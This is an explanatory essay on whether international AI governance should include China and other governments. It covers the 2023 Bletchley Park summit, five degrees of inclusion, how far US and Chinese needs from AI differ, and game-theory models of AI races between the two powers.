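# Should AI governance include China and other governments?

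## The question and the argument for including China

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. The United States and China together account for most of the world's advances in the technology, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), and their governments are strategic rivals. Officials and researchers disagree about whether the two should make rules for AI together, and about which other countries should join them. The disagreement became public in 2023, when Britain had to decide whom to invite to the first global summit on AI safety.

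### The invitation to Bletchley Park

The British government announced the AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Most of the arguments about China came up at a workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held while the guest list was still open. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, reported that several participants saw the summit as perhaps the only chance to bring China in, because the OECD and the G7, two groups of mostly rich democracies, would probably leave China out by default, and the United Nations might struggle to make progress. Chinese officials would also adopt a framework more readily if they had helped to write it, and their own AI policy was not yet settled.

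At least one participant disagreed, arguing that with China present, other governments might lose interest, delegates might quarrel more, and some subjects would become hard to discuss freely. A Project Syndicate commentary named governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens as one such subject.

The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defended Britain's invitation to China by arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI while shutting out a leading AI nation (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). In a written answer to Parliament in October, the junior minister Scully (2023, *China*) gave the same reason and added that the invitation was in the national interest. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued more broadly in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI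 power. Politicians in both main parties agreed with him, including Labour's Darren Jones and the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose (both quoted in UKTN, 2023).

Japan thought it was too early to involve China and wanted "like-minded" countries to reach a consensus first, according to Huw Roberts in Hüsch and colleagues' *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*. Sunak's predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw China's invitation and warned that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought that engagement only made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a tougher policy towards Beijing, called the invitation broadly good news, though he conceded that China might see what everyone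 else was doing and then do its own thing.

The Chinese government also had reservations. On 17 October the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. A day later President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for cooperation and opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Two days before the summit, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) described Beijing as still leaving itself room to withdraw. Chinese state media also objected to the prospect of a partial invitation. Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* quoted an expert who saw it as an American-style attempt to form a "small circle" of allies.

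China got roughly a half-invitation. On the first day of the summit, Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, shared a stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and resolved to study them together, but took on no binding duties.

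On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments. Wu's ministry told journalists afterwards that he had attended, although Britain had not listed him and he did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as supporters of that day's statement on testing new models before and after release, but not China. The Chinese ministry declined to explain why China was not on the list.

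Sunak claimed the result as a vindication. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he recalled that some people had said not to invite China and others that no agreement with it was possible, and said that "both were wrong". He had a point about the second group, since China signed the declaration. But Truss had predicted that China would not keep to what it signed, and there is almost no way to check that when a declaration contains no binding duties.

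### Terms

The summit was about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. Because the frontier changes as the technology advances, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold for their size or the computing power used to train them. Other writers often use "frontier AI" more loosely, as interchangeable with "foundation model" or "generative AI", as the literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes.

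A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and change the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the term this way. Openness matters to the question of China because Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, and Wu defended the practice in his speech at Bletchley. A user in Europe or Africa can run a Chinese open-weight model on local machines, regardless of what the user's government has agreed with its allies.

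AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Chinese officials use the term "content security" for a separate goal, keeping AI systems from producing politically sensitive material. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Beijing historically prioritized content security but has recently widened its attention to include AI safety.

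Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials who speak for their governments. American and Chinese officials held their first Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two presidents agreed in May 2026 that officials should talk again. Track 2 talks are between experts who have no official standing and can't make commitments for their governments. The longest-running Track 2 channel on AI is between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and has met twelve times, according to Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). The two teams needed to know what the other side meant by its terms, so they drew up parallel glossaries, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and a Chinese counterpart.

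### Five degrees of inclusion

"Including China" needs the same care. Inclusion is a government's part in making or keeping AI rules, and it can be slight or far-reaching.

At the lowest degree, the people drafting a text *consult* a government, which means they ask for its view but remain free to ignore it. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit, works this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China among the governments that nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the content. The United States is not on the list, so the scale can also measure American participation. Some advocates of cooperation want little more than this. A commentary in China Daily called for joint work on how models behave and how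 to stress-test them, but not for "shared rules or harmonized laws".

A government is *in the room* when its officials attend and can speak. Seely and Duncan Smith disagreed about this degree of inclusion. Seely hoped that talking with China might change it, while Duncan Smith saw the talking itself as weakness. Wu's unannounced presence on the second day shows how limited this degree of inclusion can be.

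A *signatory* puts its name to a common text. China signed the declaration but not the testing statement. Sunak measured the summit's success by whether countries signed.

A government is *bound* when it has accepted duties and would be in breach if it ignored them. The philosopher John Tasioulas, writing in the same collection as Roberts, wanted treaties restricting military and other uses of AI that threaten life on a massive scale, and thought that getting them required dealing pragmatically with China. He and the *China Daily* commentator would both support cooperating with China but would disagree about nearly everything that follows from it.

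At the highest degree, other parties check a government's conduct instead of taking its word. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes this for the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards abilities far beyond human ones, sit as the first members of its governing council, and each independently verify the other's compliance.

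Much of the disagreement over Bletchley was between people discussing different degrees of inclusion. Truss objected that China would not keep its promises. That is a strong reason not to rely on a Chinese promise that nobody can check, but a much weaker reason not to let a Chinese official make a speech. In *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, the consultant Connor Horsfall granted that Truss's prediction "may well be true" but still supported the invitation. He was asking for China to have a place in the talks and for negotiation to continue.

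### The argument

Sunak's case was that AI risks cross borders and that China is too important to leave out. A more ambitious case starts from what the two countries are trying to do with AI. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, put it forward for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, presented safety as one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation remains possible and is urgent. Put together and written out in full, the argument has five premises:

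1. The United States and China need different things from AI.
2. The difference leaves room for agreement between them.
3. Some harms from AI cross borders, and cooperation can reduce them.
4. The gain from including China exceeds the cost.
5. The barriers to cooperation can be overcome.

Therefore AI governance should include China.

A national need, in the first premise, is what a country requires AI to do for it. This may differ from what its leaders say they want and from what a shortage of chips or money forces on it. Kulacki drew the contrast from a meeting in Tokyo, where a Chinese expert described hundreds of small and medium-sized firms competing to sell AI with immediate uses, such as manufacturing robots. Kulacki wrote that a handful of very large companies dominate in the United States, and that their leaders expect a machine intelligence that will change everything. Kulacki then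 recommended cooperation without spelling out the second premise. The reasoning is presumably that two countries that want different things from AI need not fight over the same thing, and that each can give way on points that matter more to the other.

The third premise makes two claims. The first is that AI can cause harm across borders. Someone could use a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, and the victims could be anywhere, whether the culprit lives in "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi", in the words of the *Foreign Affairs* essay. The second is that governments can do things together about this harm that they cannot do separately. Roberts gave the example of a group of governments agreeing on measures to keep AI systems from helping people obtain dangerous biological information. If China is not part of the agreement, people may be able to get the same information from a Chinese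 system.

The fourth premise weighs such gains against the drawbacks of inclusion, from Seely's worry about what China would learn to the silence on surveillance that the Project Syndicate commentary predicted. The fifth is about whether cooperation is possible at all. Two researchers interviewed for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) gave opposite answers in the week of the summit. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the chip restrictions "something close to economic war" and said American diplomats were frustrated that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of shared problems. Robert Trager of Oxford University pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on despite their bad relations.

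Evidence could in principle settle four of the five premises, although the first depends on deciding what counts as a need and the fifth is a forecast. The fourth is a value judgement. Some facts are relevant to it, such as how much cooperation would lower the odds of a catastrophe and how much technical knowledge would leak. But facts can't settle how much of a technological lead a country should give up for a given gain in safety, or how much weight to give the freedom of people living under surveillance. Readers who agree on every fact could therefore still disagree about the fourth premise, and so about the "should" in the conclusion.

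The argument also depends more on some premises than on others. Sunak and his ministers never mentioned differing needs. Their case used only the last three premises, so it would still hold if the first two were false. Without the third premise, however, the first two would show that the countries could agree but would give no safety reason for doing so. The last two premises also depend on the degree of inclusion, so the argument may succeed for one degree and fail for another. Asking a Chinese scientist to comment on a draft has few downsides and meets few obstacles, whereas letting foreign inspectors check a country's most advanced AI projects could have serious downsides and meet many obstacles.

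A similar argument applies to other governments, because their needs differ from those of both powers and cross-border harms affect them too. But most of them have no frontier models to bargain with, so the case for including them depends more on a further value judgement, that people who bear a technology's risks should have a say in its rules. At Bletchley, the Chinese delegation asked for more representation of developing countries, according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* on the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government site. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) supports the same point with a survey of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. It proposes continuously assessing how far each country takes part, with consequences for the country's international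 reputation. This would move every government some way towards the fifth degree.

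## Do the United States and China need different things from AI?

Kulacki based the contrast between the two countries on a meeting in Tokyo. Much more evidence is now available to check it, including both governments' plans, figures for money and chips, and the conduct of companies on each side. But need is only one of several possible reasons for what a country does with AI.

The Chinese practice of publishing model weights shows why it is hard to infer a country's needs from what its companies do. The practice may meet a need, because cheap models that run on local machines suit a country with a very large manufacturing sector. It also fits a stated goal, since Chinese officials describe AI as an international public good. It is a business strategy as well. Chinese firms give models away to win users and then sell services around them, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple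 AI races*. And it may be a response to limited computing power, because a company that lacks the chips to serve customers around the world loses little by letting them run the model themselves.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If chips became plentiful, a practice that arose from shortage would probably fade. A business strategy would last only while it was profitable. Chinese factories would want cheap models in either case. One test of a need, then, is whether it would outlast a shortage or a change of leaders. An ageing population creates a need that passes this test. The American government's declared aim of "global dominance" is a goal, although a real need may lie behind it, such as not having to face a better-armed rival.

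### What the two governments have planned

China's main plan for using AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, published in August 2025. Under the plan, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and China should have fully entered a "smart society" by 2035. The State Council did not define what these are percentages of, so a phone with a built-in assistant might count. The targets are still ambitious, given that in almost every business function, fewer than one in ten organisations in an international survey had deployed agents in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

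AI Plus covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Most of it is about using AI in ordinary work, such as farm machinery, factory design, tutoring, medical diagnosis and care for the elderly. Under the plan, officials should promote AI agents in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and universities should consider giving course credit for contributions to open-source projects. The governance chapter calls for using AI in "cyberspace governance", including to identify information precisely and handle risks in real time. That term covers more than fraud and hacking. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) lists control over online political content among the purposes of China's existing AI regulations.

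China's current five-year plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, builds AI Plus into general economic policy. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, sets targets for the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030 and for research spending to rise by more than 7% a year. Neither target is specific to AI, and both are "anticipatory", meaning the government expects to reach them but has not made them binding.

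China's plan for the rest of the world has no such numbers. The government presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the American plan came out. Jun Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, reads it as claiming that large-scale use will define progress in AI more than laboratory breakthroughs will. Wu is sympathetic to the approach but finds that the plan's promises on sharing technology and data lack concrete mechanisms. The plan is therefore decent evidence of how Chinese officials want others to see their priorities, but weaker evidence of what those priorities are.

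The White House opens *America's AI Action Plan* by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" and writes that the country "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. In practice, that means less regulation, more electricity and chip factories, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of export controls. The plan sets no target for the percentage of people or firms using AI by a given year.

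The administration has kept adding to this plan. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' data, computers and expertise for AI-assisted research (ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*). In March 2026 the administration proposed a framework for national legislation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees this as a turn away from the hands-off policy of 2025. But the aim of staying ahead did not change, and the order's text in the Federal Register (2026) still refers to "our global AI dominance".

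In a later executive order, signed on 29 September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies now use the term for AI of every kind, so the name is not evidence that the government has set out to build machines that exceed human ability.

The official plans differ as the first premise suggests. Chinese officials set dates for widespread use of AI, while American officials prioritize the most powerful systems and the national lead. But plans describe goals and strategies, so to understand what the two countries need, it helps to look at what they have, lack and already use.

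### What the figures can and cannot show

The table's investment data come from Stanford HAI, its computing power estimates from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and its robot counts from The Next Web (2026).

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Stanford HAI |
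| Part of that for generative AI | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | Stanford HAI |
| Share of world AI computing power, by where chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Share of world AI computing power, by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% (all companies) | Epoch AI |
| Industrial robots installed, latest year reported | 34,200 | 295,000 | The Next Web |

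The investment figures cover only private financing and leave out China's government guidance funds, which officials set up to earn returns and advance state priorities. Those funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or less than $8 billion a year on average. Adding that average to the Chinese figure for 2025 would still leave the United States ahead by about 14 to 1. The true ratio could be lower, since state spending was probably uneven and Beijing announced another $138 billion fund for AI and other technologies in March 2025.

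The investment gap is real, but it is poor evidence of national need because it depends on how much capital investors have and what returns they expect. Stanford HAI found that the American government's own contracts and grants for AI came to only about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, so most of the huge American investment in frontier models comes from private investors. If they turned out to be wrong about the returns, the country's needs would not change.

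The figures for computing power mainly reflect limits on Chinese companies' access to chips, so they don't show how many chips those companies would buy in an open market. One figure counts chips by location and the other by owner. The count by owner excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the computing power in China. Still, no plausible correction would bring China level with the United States.

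Robot purchases are better evidence of need, because a factory owner usually buys a robot for a particular job. China's share of the world's industrial robot installations rose from 51.1% in 2023 to 54% in 2024. But many industrial robots use little AI, and a country with more factories will buy more robots even if its factories need them no more than American ones do.

Ageing gives China a reason to automate that should last for decades. Its population has been shrinking since 2022. The American workforce is ageing too, though immigration has slowed the process. In its five-year plan, the Chinese government lists demographic change among its challenges, calls for robots in sectors that are short of workers, and aims to raise the share of nursing beds in elderly-care institutions from 68% to 73% by 2030. But the government also warns in the plan of considerable pressure on employment, and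 AI Plus includes measures to limit job losses from AI. Officials who are worried about unemployed graduates this year may not want the automation that the country will need in 2040.

The adoption data fit this contrast less well. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations worldwide used AI in 2025, with generative AI use growing fastest in China and Europe. However, growth rates depend on the starting point, and the surveyed organisations may not be typical. The United States ranked only 24th in population-wide use of generative AI, at 28.3%, despite its lead in building the technology. That could mean that Americans have less use for it, but it could equally mean that the United States most needs wider adoption and that its companies and government have been concentrating on something else.

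Open-weight releases are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Their popularity is evidence of what developers around the world want, but it does not establish that China needs to give its models away. According to Brookings, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face. In early 2026, developers were uploading more new models built on Chinese ones than on American ones. Developers in Silicon Valley use Chinese models too. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model.

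### Evidence against a clean contrast

American officials want open models as well. The Action Plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" and argues that such models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic" value, as FedScoop reported. It also has headings on adoption by business, government and the armed forces. It says that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", which a Chinese planner could also have written. The president's order of June 2026 also paired dominance with faster adoption across government and industry.

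Some leading Chinese companies openly pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of achieving it, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole concentrate on other things, such as making models efficient. Others in China hope to reach AGI by having AI systems do the research that improves the next generation of AI, the route OpenAI also favours. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, China is some way from doing so.

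ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether the Chinese government is racing to AGI too. The Believer can point to the official attention and new money that followed DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The Skeptic can reply that the enthusiasm went largely into applications, with companies adding DeepSeek's model to products such as messaging apps and air conditioners, and that the state has not pooled national resources behind a single AGI project. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) sides with the Skeptic.

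The five-year plan gives the Believer some newer evidence. It commits the government to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" and to studying the feasibility of ultra-large computing clusters. The government also promised "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced technologies, and researchers noticed a new confidence in the document (MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026)). But general AI gets one clause, in a sentence that also covers agents and robots, whereas the AI Plus programme gets a box with six headings. Length is at best a rough guide to priorities, since a short clause can cover a large budget. Still, a government orders a feasibility study before it has decided to build. Beijing seems to be keeping the option of AGI open while putting most of its effort into applications.

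The American government may not be racing to AGI in quite the way its language suggests, either. The Wire China found the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI than the Biden administration had been, and more concerned with keeping American AI technology ahead worldwide. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* replayed a clip in which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States leads, China trails, and "we want to make sure that we keep that lead". Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether it has a finish line that gives the first to cross it a permanent advantage. If it doesn't, the United States may want to stay ahead without needing to reach AGI first.

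The two countries' needs look most alike in defence. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. A month later Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, aiming for "technological overmatch against every adversary" (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)). In its five-year plan, China commits to meeting the modernisation goal for its army's centenary, in 2027, on schedule. AI Plus has no military chapter, but in it the State Council calls for AI to help in "maintaining and shaping national security". Each army needs to avoid being weaker than the other. Published plans are least informative about defence, however, because governments keep much of their military AI work secret.

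### Whose needs?

So far "China" and "the United States" have stood for everyone in each country. This shorthand hides internal disagreements that bear directly on whether the two countries need different things from AI.

The clearest American case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Klare recounts, Anthropic insisted during contract talks in February 2026 that the military should not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". The June memorandum then gave the government power to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Both sides could say they were serving the American national interest.

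Chinese policy is less uniform than it may look from abroad. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe AI policymaking there as highly contested among many actors, despite the national government's influence. AI Plus leads almost directly to one conflict of interest: manufacturers benefit from free or cheap models, but the companies that make them need revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms take in only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Provinces differ too, with the coast ahead of the interior.

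Kulacki's contrast between many small Chinese firms and a few American giants also doesn't match what Chinese officials are trying to build. In a separate plan for manufacturing, they call for 1,000 model enterprises and many specialised small firms, but also two or three companies that dominate their "ecosystem" and have global influence (CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*).

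Control of information raises more sharply the question of whose needs count as a country's. The Communist Party needs AI systems that do not undermine its hold on political speech, but a Chinese hospital or student may not. The American government also has views on what models should say. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from using models with what the administration regards as ideological bias. But that order applies to the government's own use of AI, whereas the Chinese rules apply to services for the public and carry fines. This is one of the largest differences between the two countries' needs if those needs are defined by the people in power, but it mostly disappears if they are defined by what the population requires.

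The first meaning matters more for an agreement between governments, because governments sign it. But a government also has to get its own companies and armed forces to comply. A deal that suits China's industrial planners could still fail if the army or the leading laboratories saw no benefit in it.

### Would China's aims change if it had the chips?

The strongest objection to the premise is that China may focus on applications out of necessity. On this view, Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models and practical products because American export controls keep them from buying enough advanced chips, and they would behave like American companies if they had the chips.

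Brookings attributes the Chinese approach to AI partly to chip controls and smaller budgets, alongside government policy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, which no Chinese group of companies can match. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a meeting in Beijing in January 2026 that the chance of a Chinese firm overtaking the American leaders within three to five years was below 20%. An engineer who thinks the odds are that poor has good reason to compete on something else. The scale of chip smuggling also shows how badly some Chinese buyers want the best chips.

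China favoured spreading AI through its economy and society before the chip shortage, so the shortage can't have caused that preference. Its Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus programmes date from 2015, seven years before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that Chinese policy from 2015 to 2018 was mainly about this kind of adoption. The evidence isn't perfectly clean, because the United States had already stopped Intel and others from supplying high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories in 2015. China's ambition to lead in research is also just as old. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) notes that the national plan of 2017 included major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025 and a place among the world's main centres of AI innovation by 2030.

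The closest thing to a test of China's priorities came when Washington relaxed its export controls and allowed sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chip industry. If it had wanted frontier models above all else, it should have let its companies buy as many of the chips as they could. The limits show that the government was willing to give up computing power in the short run, so it does not see itself in a sprint to AGI in which every month counts. But they do not show that Beijing prefers applications to frontier models, because a government that expected a long contest and feared that Washington might cut off supplies again would also build up its own chip industry first. This was also the government's decision, and Chinese AI companies might well have chosen differently.

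If agents reached 90% of Chinese users or devices, running them would take an enormous amount of computing power. AI Plus therefore gives China a reason to want more chips even if nobody there cares about AGI, and a company that acquired chips to serve factories could use some of them to train larger models. Electricity is unlikely to hold China back. Its reserve of generating capacity has never fallen below 80%, whereas an ageing grid may limit the growth of American data centres. A Lowy Institute commentary warns that China might do better than the United States once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

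If China had plenty of chips, it would probably do more frontier AI work without using less AI in its factories. DeepSeek and Alibaba already want to build general AI and would have the means to try harder, and the government has kept open the option of supporting them. China would still have the needs that come from its ageing population, large manufacturing sector and the Party's control of information, because none of these depends on the supply of chips. The United States offers some evidence for this, since it has most of the world's AI chips and its government still wants factories, laboratories and offices to use more AI.

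The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form than Kulacki's. The two countries need many of the same things from AI but rank them differently, and the chip shortage explains some of the difference in what they do today. The shortage may last for several years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. But Beijing is working to end the shortage, and an agreement that relied on China's lack of interest in frontier models would depend on the shortage continuing.

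## Do different needs make agreement easier or harder?

If the United States and China rank the same needs differently, each can give way on what it values less. A government that mostly wants AI in factories and hospitals should find it easier to accept limits on its most powerful models than one that wants the most powerful models in the world. But the two sides would also have to agree on rules, and countries that use AI for different purposes may want different ones. The second premise therefore depends on how strongly each side wants to race and on whether both could want the same rules.

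### A game with two players

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a simple way to examine why countries might race. Suppose each country must either rush or be careful, which means testing its models thoroughly and holding back any it cannot control. Neither knows in advance what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to the two countries, with the American payoff first.

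| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The United States rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China would each rather both be careful (3 points each) than both rush (2 points each). But if China is careful, the United States gets 4 by rushing and only 3 by being careful. If China rushes, the United States gets 2 by rushing and only 1 by being careful. Rushing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both rush and get 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

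Now suppose China mainly wants AI for ordinary work, so that rushing alone is worth only 2.5 to it instead of 4. China would rather be careful, provided the United States is careful too. But the United States still does better by rushing, no matter what China does. Chinese officials can work this out, and if the United States rushes, China gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful, so both countries still rush. The result is the same if the United States is the one that mainly wants AI for ordinary work.

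If rushing alone is worth only 2.5 to each country, mutual care becomes stable, meaning that neither country can gain by abandoning it alone. Mutual rushing is also stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Suppose each country thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*. Being careful is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and rushing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Being careful is worth at least as much as rushing only if each country is at least two-thirds confident that the other will be careful. The required confidence falls to a half if rushing alone is worth 2, and rises to about 91% if it is worth 2.9.

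Different needs therefore help only if neither China nor the United States cares too much about being ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent gave some idea of Washington's view in May 2026, when he told CNBC that the two countries would not be having the same discussions about AI safety if China were as far ahead as the United States is now (quoted in Domino Theory).

A trade could extend this limit. Suppose rushing alone is still worth 4 to the United States and 2.5 to China. China offers a concession that lowers its own payoff by 0.25 and raises that of the United States by 1.25, and will withdraw it if the United States rushes. Mutual care is now worth 4.25 to the United States and 2.75 to China, so neither can do better by rushing. The deal works only because the two countries value the concession differently, which makes it the most persuasive case for the second premise. It also works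 only if China can tell whether the United States is being careful.

One obvious trade would have the United States relax its export controls on advanced chips in return for China doing more on safety. This trade fits the pattern badly, because the United States would be giving up something it thinks its lead depends on. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, opposes such a bargain for another reason. Safety is a hard and changing problem, Sheehan argues, and a government that works on it half-heartedly, as a favour to a rival, won't make real progress. This seems right for research and testing, which need sustained effort, but less convincing for a simple limit that a government could keep grudgingly, such as a ban on using AI for a particular military task.

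### Models of technology races

Researchers who have built more detailed models of technology races disagree about which kind of game the two countries are playing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows progress, so a country that pauses alone loses ground, and both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula for security has no term for a catastrophe, which helps explain why the countries do too little to avoid one. And if the coefficient is 1, slowing down by the same amount leaves both countries' security unchanged.

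In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) include the danger in the payoffs and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if the other did. The race is then a trust dilemma, with the same two stable outcomes as the game in which rushing alone is worth 2.5 to each side.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an older model, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards a rival if that rival wins safely. With no enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to give up safety for speed. Different needs could affect enmity. If China's planners could get what they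 need for their factories while American companies led, their enmity in this sense would be low. But they would also have to believe that the United States would let them have it, and the export controls give them reason to doubt that.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. Everything then depends on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the researchers plot, their formulas give these results:

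- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, losing the race is less disastrous and the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. They also drop when it is more uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence.

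The results change if one state is ahead. If its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both go at the same speed, it will match a pause by its rival however mild the catastrophe would be. But the state behind will match a pause only if the catastrophe would be more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome in which the leader pauses and the other races "Subversion". This possibility suggests that Bessent was only half right, because a large American lead may make Washington more willing to show restraint but Beijing less willing.

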